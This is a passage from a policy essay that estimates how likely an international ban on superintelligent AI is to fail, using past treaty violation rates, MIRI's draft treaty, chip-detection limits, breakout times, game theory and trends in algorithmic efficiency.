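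After admitting to the programme, Russia agreed in September 1992 to give the Americans and British access to its military biological facilities, but negotiations over how to do this ended unsuccessfully in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders and that nobody knew whether or when the programme had ended. Russia denies having biological weapons, but NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports continuing concern among Western officials and analysts.

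If we count only the Soviet programme, the convention has had one violation in 51 years, or about 2% a year. That looks better than the NPT's record, but the violation lasted at least seventeen years, so somebody was cheating for at least a third of the time the convention has existed. When breaches can stay hidden for that long, that share is more informative than the rate at which cheating begins.

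If the convention's purpose is to prevent biological warfare, that purpose has survived so far. Nobody has proved that a member used biological weapons in war after 1975, and Leitenberg found almost no sign that the Soviet programme spread such weapons to other countries. But if the purpose is to keep countries from having these weapons at all, the Soviet violation defeated it immediately. A ban on ASI is closer to the second case, because its supporters fear that an ASI would be dangerous as soon as it existed, whatever its owners planned to do with it.

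### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. Production had to end worldwide by 2010, and countries reported that it had. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains how scientists discovered that someone was still making CFC-11.

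The amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling since the early 1990s, and scientists expected it to fall faster after 2010, when there would be no new supply and only old foam and cooling equipment would still leak the gas. Instead, measurements from thirteen remote sites in two networks showed that the decline had slowed by 2013. Scientists know roughly how quickly the atmosphere destroys CFC-11, so they could calculate how much was entering the air each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, put average emissions at 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 69,000 tonnes in 2014–2018.

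To find the source, researchers measured CFC-11 in polluted air reaching two stations in eastern Asia and used wind records to work out where the air had come from. They traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of a chemical used to make CFC-11, and of another usually produced alongside it, changed in the same way, so the source was probably new production and not just leaks from old products. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase, because the measuring networks have gaps.

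Scientists reported the increase in 2018, about five years after it began. China carried out inspections later that year and in 2019. The inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, but global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the violation. Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably the reason. They estimate that the illegal production will add less than 2.5% to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere, as long as emissions stay down.

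The Montreal Protocol has had one known large violation in the sixteen years since 2010, or about 6% a year, and it did not defeat the protocol's purpose. The ozone layer can tolerate a few years of cheating because the damage depends on the total amount of gas released. Inspectors did not have to find most of the factories responsible to bring emissions down.

### Comparing the two rates

The table gives both rates for each treaty. A treaty has more than one row where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as defeating the treaty's purpose.

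| Treaty and purpose | Years | Violations | Yearly rate | Defeats | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT: no country that joined builds a bomb | 56 | 6 | 11% | 1 | 1.8% |
| NPT: no further country builds a bomb | 56 | 6 | 11% | 4 | 7% |
| Biological weapons: no member uses them in war | 51 | 1 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Biological weapons: no member has them | 51 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| Montreal Protocol: the ozone layer recovers | 16 | 1 | 6% | 0 | 0% |

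Six times as many countries have violated the NPT as members as have built a bomb after joining. Iraq, Romania, Libya, Iran and Syria have all broken the rules but have not built a bomb, partly because building one takes years, which gives other governments time to respond with inspections, sanctions or air strikes. Under a ban on ASI, the gap between the rate of violations and the rate of completed projects would be smaller if a violator could finish before anybody reacted.

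The second and fourth rows are the most relevant to an ASI ban, because an ASI built by a country outside the ban would be just as dangerous as one built by a member, and the ban would have failed as soon as anyone possessed one. If the yearly risk were constant, a ban with the 7% rate would have about an 11% chance of lasting thirty years, and a ban with the 2% rate would have about a 55% chance. The highest violation rate in the table, 11%, would give only a 3% chance of avoiding any violation for thirty years. Supporters of a ban should therefore expect violations and plan to stop them before anyone reaches ASI.

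### Why the rates are uncertain

These figures come from very few cases. One nuclear-armed former NPT member in 56 years is statistically compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.05% to 10% a year. The zero for the Montreal Protocol does not prove that it was safe either, because a regime with a 17% chance of defeat each year would still have a 5% chance of lasting sixteen years. Both calculations assume that the yearly risk stays constant, which the history of the NPT makes doubtful.

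The official counts also leave out violations that nobody has discovered. The IAEA made no finding of non-compliance in the NPT's first twenty years and then made three between 1991 and 1993. The findings came because a war had exposed Iraq and inspectors had begun to look harder, not because governments had suddenly begun to cheat. In 1988, a count of proven violations of the Biological Weapons Convention would have been zero, even though what may have been the largest violation in its history was under way. Even the defeat of a ban can stay secret for a while. South Africa announced its nuclear weapons only after dismantling them.

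The rate also depends on which countries we count. If we spread the NPT's single case across its roughly 190 members, a given member has about a 0.01% chance of building a bomb each year, but most members have never tried. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts thirty-one countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Most countries that launched a programme therefore succeeded, although many of these programmes predate the NPT. For an ASI ban, the few countries with advanced AI industries matter far more than the average country.

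Choosing treaties that are still in force makes bans look more durable than they are. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited the size of the great powers' fleets, collapsed after Japan left them. Including such agreements would probably raise the failure rate. But a larger sample would also include many agreements that had weak support and little monitoring, so counting more treaties can't settle the question by itself.

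### How well the comparison fits AI

All three regimes have survived failures that would have ended a ban on ASI. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, four years after the NPT came into force, but the treaty continued and most governments still consider it valuable. If the treaty had needed to prevent every new nuclear power, it would have failed then. The Biological Weapons Convention would have failed on its first day if a single secret programme had counted as failure. Diplomats call treaties successful when they merely limit a problem, so in this respect the historical record makes an ASI ban look more promising than it should.

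The nuclear record may also overstate how likely an ASI ban is to be broken. By 1970 five countries had already tested nuclear weapons, so later builders knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make one. Nobody has built an ASI, so a ban would have to prevent its invention, which is usually easier than preventing other countries from copying something that exists. This advantage shrinks as permitted AI systems get closer to ASI, and it would disappear if somebody stole or published a working system, since software is far easier to copy than a uranium plant.

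A banned AI project would probably be harder to detect than illegal CFC-11 production was. CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, so scientists could notice illegal production from thousands of miles away without anyone's permission. An AI project gives off no such gas. Inspectors could look for the heavy electricity use and specialised chips of large data centres, but a small project might resemble ordinary computing. Biological weapons research can also pass for something legal, in its case medicine, and it took a defector to expose the Soviet programme. However, that programme faced no inspections, so a treaty with strong inspections might do much better.

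A ban on ASI would also restrict the strongest countries more than the NPT does, because the NPT lets the five original nuclear powers keep their weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention made no such exception, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. The Montreal Protocol applies to every country and has worked well, but manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. Less capable AI might be an adequate substitute for ASI for most commercial purposes, but it would be a poor one if a government wanted ASI in order to dominate its rivals.

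Browne's point that no state gains from a technology nobody can control is also the main reason to expect less cheating on an AI ban than on earlier weapons bans. A government can store bombs or anthrax and threaten others with them, but an uncontrollable ASI would endanger the people who built it. Anyone who believes this has a selfish reason to obey the ban, even if nobody is watching. Members of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention have a weaker reason to comply.

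The Soviet case suggests that the danger of an accident may not be enough to stop a banned programme. The Sverdlovsk accident killed more than sixty people, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for another thirteen years. Soviet leaders were willing to risk their citizens' lives, although they might have behaved differently if an accident could have killed the leaders themselves. Leaders may also fear a rival's cheating more than their own. Before the convention was signed, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States was continuing a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg concludes that this did not affect the Soviet decision. Still, a leader who believed a similar story about ASI might decide that a risky project at home was better than a rival's.

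Self-preservation also doesn't restrain people who don't believe in the danger, and they are the most likely to cheat. Suppose twenty groups could build an ASI, and each has a 5% chance of convincing itself that its design is safe. If their judgements are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will go ahead. Clear public evidence of the danger would help a lot, because it would make most of the groups cautious at the same time. Experts currently disagree about the risk, so the motive to obey a ban is likely to be weaker than it would be if they agreed.

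People who study these precedents draw different lessons from them. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that, despite decades of effort, more countries than ever before have obtained nuclear weapons. That is true, but that count can only go up, and most of the countries in Bleek's list never acquired any. NOAA draws a hopeful lesson from CFC-11, that good monitoring let governments correct the problem before it did much harm. Some writers on AI are also hopeful, pointing out that regulation nearly stopped nuclear power station construction in the United States for decades, without a world government and while the rest of the economy kept growing. But nuclear power was an expensive industry with plenty of alternatives, so its restriction is weak evidence about a technology that might give its owner a decisive advantage.

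Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks that existing institutions might manage a fifty-year pause but that a thousand-year pause would need something much more drastic. The three treaties are consistent with his view of a fifty-year pause, but they provide no evidence about a thousand-year one, because the oldest has been in force for only 56 years.

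## Estimating the chance that someone defects or builds in secret

Earlier treaties give a rough range for how often bans fail, but they banned things very unlike ASI. Another way to estimate the hazard is to work out how somebody could get around an actual proposal. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is detailed enough for this. It restricts both computing power and research, because progress in either could make up for limits on the other.

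### How the draft agreement would work

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues think these two countries could bring in nearly all the others, using sanctions where persuasion failed. They would need the other countries to join because a halt by the two leaders alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. The table lists the main parts of the draft and the failure each should prevent.

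| Part | Rule | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint leadership | The United States and China run the agreement and press others to join | One country stops while another carries on |
| Training limits | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and monitoring above 10^22 | Someone trains a more capable model |
| Chip limit | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites | Someone trains a model out of inspectors' sight |
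| Chip tracking | Governments register existing chips and follow new ones from the factory | Someone builds up a secret stock of chips |
| Research limits | No research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train; inspectors interview researchers | Better methods make the chip limit useless |
| Whistleblower protection | Asylum and protection from retaliation | A secret project keeps its staff quiet |
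| Enforcement | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes | A known violator carries on |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10^24, where the prohibition begins. Anyone who wanted to break the training limit quickly would therefore also need an illegal cluster.

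Breaking the training limit would not by itself produce an ASI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 isn't one, though it took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. They set a stricter limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments can't stop people from using them, but might be able to stop people from making them much more capable.

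Under the draft, any member can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. The Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and the host country must then open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China, the two countries most able to build an ASI, could therefore each veto an inspection of their own territory, and each would have to rely heavily on its own spies and satellites to check on the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no such veto, although no member has ever used it to demand a challenge inspection, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

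Finding the chips that already exist would also take time. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but Scher and colleagues' proposed timetable allows two years for the smallest ones. They think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

### The steps of a successful violation

A secret project defeats the ban only if someone attempts one, other governments miss it until it is too late, nobody stops it, and it produces an ASI. The yearly hazard is the chance that someone tries that year, multiplied by the chance of each later step given the steps before it.

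Governments may find a project in time and still fail to stop it, so the table separates early discovery from late discovery. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Step | Governments find it too late | Governments find it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Someone starts a serious project this year | 10% | 10% |
| Governments find it at this stage | 30% | 70% |
| Nobody stops it | 80% | 20% |
| It produces an ASI | 20% | 20% |
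| All of these happen | 0.48% | 0.28% |

Together the two columns give a hazard of 0.76% a year. At that rate, a ban would have about an 80% chance of lasting thirty years and a 47% chance of lasting a hundred.

The 10% is close to the rate at which the IAEA has found NPT members in non-compliance. The 20% chance of success is harder to justify, because nobody knows how difficult ASI is to build. If secret ASI projects succeeded as often as past nuclear weapons programmes (ten out of seventeen), the hazard would be about 2.2% a year, not far from the rate at which NPT members have built a bomb.

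Halving the chance that someone tries, or the chance that a project succeeds, would halve the hazard. Halving the chance of late discovery would only reduce it from 0.76% to 0.58%. Even if governments found every project in time, the hazard would be 0.4%, because they would fail to stop a fifth of those projects. On these figures, the hazard depends most on whether anyone tries and whether they are capable of succeeding.

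This calculation understates the value of better detection, because people who expect governments to catch them are less likely to try. If halving the chance of late discovery also reduced attempts from 10% to 7% a year, the hazard would fall to 0.41%.

The steps also depend on the size of the project, since a larger project is more likely to succeed but easier to find. The greatest danger probably comes from the smallest project that could still build an ASI.

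### How large a secret project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a cluster can get before each kind of check stops working. They conclude that governments could keep monitoring known chips and tracking new ones even if dangerous AI needed far fewer chips than it does now. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Chips that someone has already hidden are much harder to find.

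The next table combines their findings with the training times that Scher and colleagues give.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Difficult to hide, but perhaps not impossible |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Usually visible to satellites if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
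| 100 | 117 days | Fits inside a 12-metre container |

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre mainly through its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers to remove it. The site needs only about 2,000 square metres, and very few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones.

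Those results are for sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government concealed its chips, outsiders could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a secret site might not need the public grid. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody knows yet whether such sites could be large enough to train leading models.

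Sales records provide another check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a fuller search would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would only loosely limit the size of a secret cluster. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 hidden chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, three hundred times the draft's limit.

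These studies estimate how large a cluster must be for governments to find it, not the probability of finding it, so their results can't directly replace the 30% in the earlier table. The figure of 10,000 chips also comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller clusters. A 30% chance of late discovery is probably too high if an ASI needs 100,000 chips, and much too low if 1,000 are enough.

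Secret research would be even harder to find than secret chips. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, a scale he considers "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to go beyond today's best models would eventually need more chips.

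Anyone building in secret would also need skilled colleagues, any of whom might talk. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for inspectors to keep track of many of them. Scher suggests rewarding informants, as the American financial regulator does. It has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. He guesses that a ban would reduce research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative. Whistleblowers would help less if AI systems could do most of the research, because a secret project would then need far fewer people.

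### Breakout time

Finding a project helps only if governments still have time to stop it. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what the rules permit to something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

Suppose inspectors need six months to notice a violation, and governments need another four to agree on a response and carry it out. A breakout time of one year leaves two months to spare, but if the breakout time is eight months, the response comes too late, even if the inspectors have strong evidence.

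A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same idea to an AI pause, with a breakout time of at least two to three years. The longer target leaves room for error, because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. If the true breakout time is only a third of the estimate, a three-year target still leaves governments a year, while a one-year target leaves them four months. Under the proposal, an AI counts as dangerous once it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons, which could happen well before ASI.

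Permitting more capable models shortens the breakout time more than proportionally, because a capable model can help researchers build its successor. Enriched uranium, by contrast, does not help anyone enrich more uranium. Suppose four equal steps separate permitted AI from dangerous AI. The first step takes a year, and each new model lets researchers complete the next step 1.5 times as fast as the last. All four steps then take 2.4 years. If the rules already permitted the model that the first step produces, a violator would need only 1.4 years for the other three, so removing a quarter of the steps would cut the time by about two-fifths.

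The September proposal says that, at the current pace, AI may be only one or two years from improving itself without help. If so, a freeze at today's level would not be enough to reach the target. Governments would also have to reduce the number of chips anyone may hold or delete the most capable models. The proposal leans toward deleting GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. But this wouldn't set a violator back very far, because people can already download models only six to eight months behind the best.

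Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic measure of having governments dismantle the existing chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of current AI, and they are optimistic that good inspections and a willingness to act would be enough.

Their optimism partly reflects the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem able to speed up ASI development much. Stronger models have come out since. If a permitted model can do much of the research itself, inspectors have to check what people are using it for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In the table of steps, a shorter breakout time would raise both the chance that governments find a project too late and the chance that the project succeeds.

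### Open withdrawal by a great power

Better detection doesn't stop a country from leaving openly. Under the draft, a member may withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build an ASI, the remaining members may use force.

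These terms might work against a small country, but they are much less convincing against the United States or China. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war, and nobody could force either to hand over its chips first. A superpower that left the ban could keep its engineers, chips and data centres, so its breakout time might be short.

Scher and colleagues mention the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer comply either. Suspicion of cheating can therefore lead to open withdrawal, so the two risks are not independent. A ban on ASI would be especially vulnerable to this because each side would know that small hidden clusters are hard to find.

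Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each superpower has a 1% chance of leaving each year. The chance that at least one leaves is then about 2% a year, more than twice the annual risk from secret projects in the table. With both risks, a ban would have only about a 44% chance of lasting thirty years. The end of the ban would not immediately produce an ASI, and other governments might persuade the country that left to return, but they would have to do so while both superpowers were tempted to race.

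Scher and colleagues list stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The two superpowers could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently disable the chips. They could also design new chips to stop working without regular permission from several countries, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Any of these would lengthen the breakout time of a superpower that left. But each government would have to accept that its rival could shut down much of its AI industry during an unrelated dispute, which would be hard for countries that need such safeguards because they distrust each other.

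### Whether governments would want to cheat

How often governments try to cheat or leave depends on what they expect to gain. People sometimes describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that it may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

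In his example, if one of two countries rushes ahead and builds ASI first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise that country leads the world. If its rival gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is only 10%, and otherwise the resulting world is somewhere in value between one led by the country and one led by its rival.

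Putting numbers on how much a country values each outcome makes the incentives easier to see, though Carlsmith does not do this. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world led by its rival at 40, a shared world at 70, and a world it leads at 100. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the average value of each choice to that country.

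| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

The country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or rushes. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 57% likely to do the same. Inspections are therefore useful even when neither side wants to cheat, because each needs to be confident that the other will hold back. Carlsmith warns that a government can cause the race it fears by assuming its rival will defect.

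The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the country cares more about winning. If a shared world is worth only 50 to it, mutual restraint is worth 45 and rushing alone is still worth 50. The country would then rush whatever its rival did, even though it would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

A government might also rush because it thinks the danger is small. Suppose its leaders believe the risk of extinction is 10% if they build ASI first and 2% if both sides wait. With the original values, rushing alone is worth 90 and mutual restraint about 69. Waiting would be better only if they valued a shared world at least 92% as much as a world they led. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. That should be true for a government that cares mainly about survival, but one that cares a lot about beating its rivals may still rush.

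Carlsmith adds that leaders who see no real danger may prefer a race to a mutual halt. Such leaders could inherit a ban that they might never have signed themselves. The United States holds at least seven presidential elections in any thirty-year period, and the winner of any of them could be someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

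## How cheaper computing and better algorithms raise the risk each year

The chance that someone breaks a ban may fall from year to year if inspectors improve, but it may also rise, because building an ASI would probably get easier. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, and better chips make that computing power cheaper. A project that needs a huge data centre in the first year of a ban might fit in a basement by the twentieth.

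Suppose building an ASI today would take 100,000 H100 chips. If the requirement fell threefold every year, 1,000 chips would be enough after about four years, and a secret cluster of that size is much harder to find. If it fell by a factor of only 1.3 a year, reaching 1,000 chips would take about eighteen years. How quickly the hazard rises therefore depends on how fast methods have been improving and whether a ban would slow that improvement.

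### How fast training has become more efficient

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model of the same quality. A rate of 3× means that training an equally good model takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a fall of about 2.8× a year (range 1.8× to 5.3×). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, a guess of 4× by Dario Amodei and an estimate of 3× based on the falling prices of open models.

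These are mostly figures about the past. A more recent estimate is higher but very uncertain. Individual tests of AI soon become too easy to be informative, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed that

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's score, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that share the same methods but differ in size, and then calculated how quickly b had risen among leading models. With an average k of 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about 6×.

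The weakest part of the equation is k, the rate of algorithmic progress. Only three families had enough data to estimate it, and their rates were about 4×, 5× and 20×. The full range runs from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×. The equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what other models can already do. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 60× in its title and a median of 16× across capability levels. It forecasts about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Critics replied that newer models may score well partly because their developers trained them for the tests, or because test questions had leaked into the training data. Shah, a research scientist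 at Google DeepMind, still agrees that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

Catch-up rates are a better guide to how soon many small groups could match today's leading models than to how soon anyone could build ASI. Developers can catch up by copying the methods behind an existing model or training a smaller model on its answers, but nobody has an ASI to copy. Going beyond today's leading models would require new discoveries.

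Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data. If so, a ban on research into algorithms would do little unless it also covered work on data.

Hardware improves more slowly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) uses Epoch data from 2024 to estimate that computing performance per dollar grows about 1.3× a year. If the trend continued, the computing capacity of sixteen H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $36,000 in 2035.

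### How long sixteen chips would take to catch up

MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips rarely reach full speed in training. At 40% utilisation, sixteen of them perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year.

Suppose a leading model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The owner of the sixteen chips would need methods 2,500 times as efficient to match it in a year of training. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, reaching that level takes log 2,500 / log g years. The last column of the table assumes that the owner can also replace the chips each year with ones that are 1.3× better.

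| Yearly efficiency gain | Years with the same chips | Years with improving chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 30 | 15 |
| 3× | 7 | 6 |
| 6× | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 16× | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 60× | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Better chips make a large difference only if algorithms improve slowly. The draft also counts chips by their capacity, so an owner who bought faster chips would have to keep fewer. Cheaper chips would mainly help people who were already willing to break the limit.

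The model in this example is not an ASI. Nobody knows how much compute an ASI would take, and building one might require ideas that greater efficiency can't replace. The calculation also underestimates the wait because it ignores the chips' memory and the experiments that developers run before training a model.

Other omissions make it look too long. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work, which would save ten months at 3× a year. The owner could also train for longer than a year or join other owners. A hundred permitted clusters working together would need only a 25-fold gain, which takes about three years at that rate. The draft prohibits research on this kind of distributed training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look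 for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might evade such checks.

Governments could respond by lowering the limits. But if algorithms improved by 3× a year, governments would have to divide the limits by three every year to keep the largest legal training run equally capable. The limit of sixteen H100s would fall to one in two and a half years. At 1.3× a year, this would take more than ten years, so governments would have much longer before they had to start monitoring ordinary computers.

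### What a rising hazard does to a ban

If a ban has a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. If that risk starts at 0.1% but grows by 20% a year, the ban has an even chance of lasting only about 27 years.

The second figure comes from adding up the yearly hazards, which total 0.1% × (1.2^n − 1) / 0.2 after n years. The chance of survival is roughly e^(−total), so it falls to one half when the total reaches 0.69, after about 27 years.

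| Year | Hazard in that year | Chance of lasting this long | With a constant 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 97% | 99% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 83% | 98% |
| 30 | 20% | 29% | 97% |

The two bans would look almost equally safe for the first ten years. A long record of success is therefore much less reassuring when the hazard rises each year than when it is constant, because most of the danger is still to come.

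Slowing the hazard's growth can delay failure more than lowering its initial level. Cutting the initial hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the median time to failure from 27 years to about 40. Leaving it at 0.1% but halving its growth to 10% a year would raise the median to about 45. Better inspections at the start of a ban therefore can't replace keeping the technology from advancing.

The 20% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how a ban's hazard depends on the compute that an ASI requires. If progress of 3× a year makes the hazard grow by 20% a year, each tenfold fall in the compute required raises the hazard by about 47%. With progress of 1.3× a year, the same relationship would make the hazard grow by only about 4.5% a year, and the median would be about 80 years.

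The actual hazard might not rise smoothly. It could stay close to zero while an ASI required more chips than anyone could hide, then jump within a few years. It could not grow by 20% forever, since a probability cannot exceed 100% and algorithms may approach a limit. Even if the hazard levelled off, a permanent ban would eventually fail.

### The case for a steep slowdown

Past progress in algorithms happened while companies were spending more every year. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If progress in algorithms depends on that growth, a ban that stopped the growth would also slow progress in algorithms.

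The best evidence that they do is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 that Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper implies. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved very little, and all the tested changes combined made small models only about eight times as efficient.

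The transformer, the design behind today's systems, replaced an older type of language model called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with the size of the training run. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, that advantage rose from about 8× to 29×, and they extrapolate that it would reach about 350× at the training scale of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data also helped more in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed only 2.6× over eleven years, or about 1.09× a year.

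So the apparently steady stream of discoveries may largely have been two old ones that helped more as companies trained larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that, on this account, the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20× over a decade, or about 1.35× a year, which is close to the slow case in the chip example.

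A limit on compute could also prevent discoveries, because a method that is valuable at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment. Barnett's 2025 paper finds that the compute used to develop new methods has grown by about 2.5× a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that continued, the median new method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, more than sixty times what the draft allows outside monitored sites.

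Progress also depends on how many people work on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time the total amount of research doubles. Research staff at leading laboratories have been growing by about 2.4× a year. If staff had always grown at this rate, all past research would equal about fourteen months of work at today's pace, and the total would double in the next ten months if the growth continued. If a ban instead cut research to 10% of its former level, the upper end of Scher's guess, the next doubling would take about twelve years, and efficiency would improve by roughly 7% a year.

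That probably exaggerates the slowdown. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them would reduce progress by less than nine-tenths, especially if the best ones carried on in secret.

Hardware progress may be easier to stop than algorithmic progress, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so a secret competitor is unlikely to appear soon. Governments could forbid better chips, but this would also hold back scientific computing, games and many other uses. Some supporters of a ban would instead require powerful chips to run only approved programs, as games consoles do.

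### The case against a steep slowdown

Many useful discoveries did not need much compute. Barnett examined 36 methods from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 and found that this was true of about half. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no computation to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving.

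These counts do not measure how useful each method was. They also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they may understate how much compute the research took. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully.

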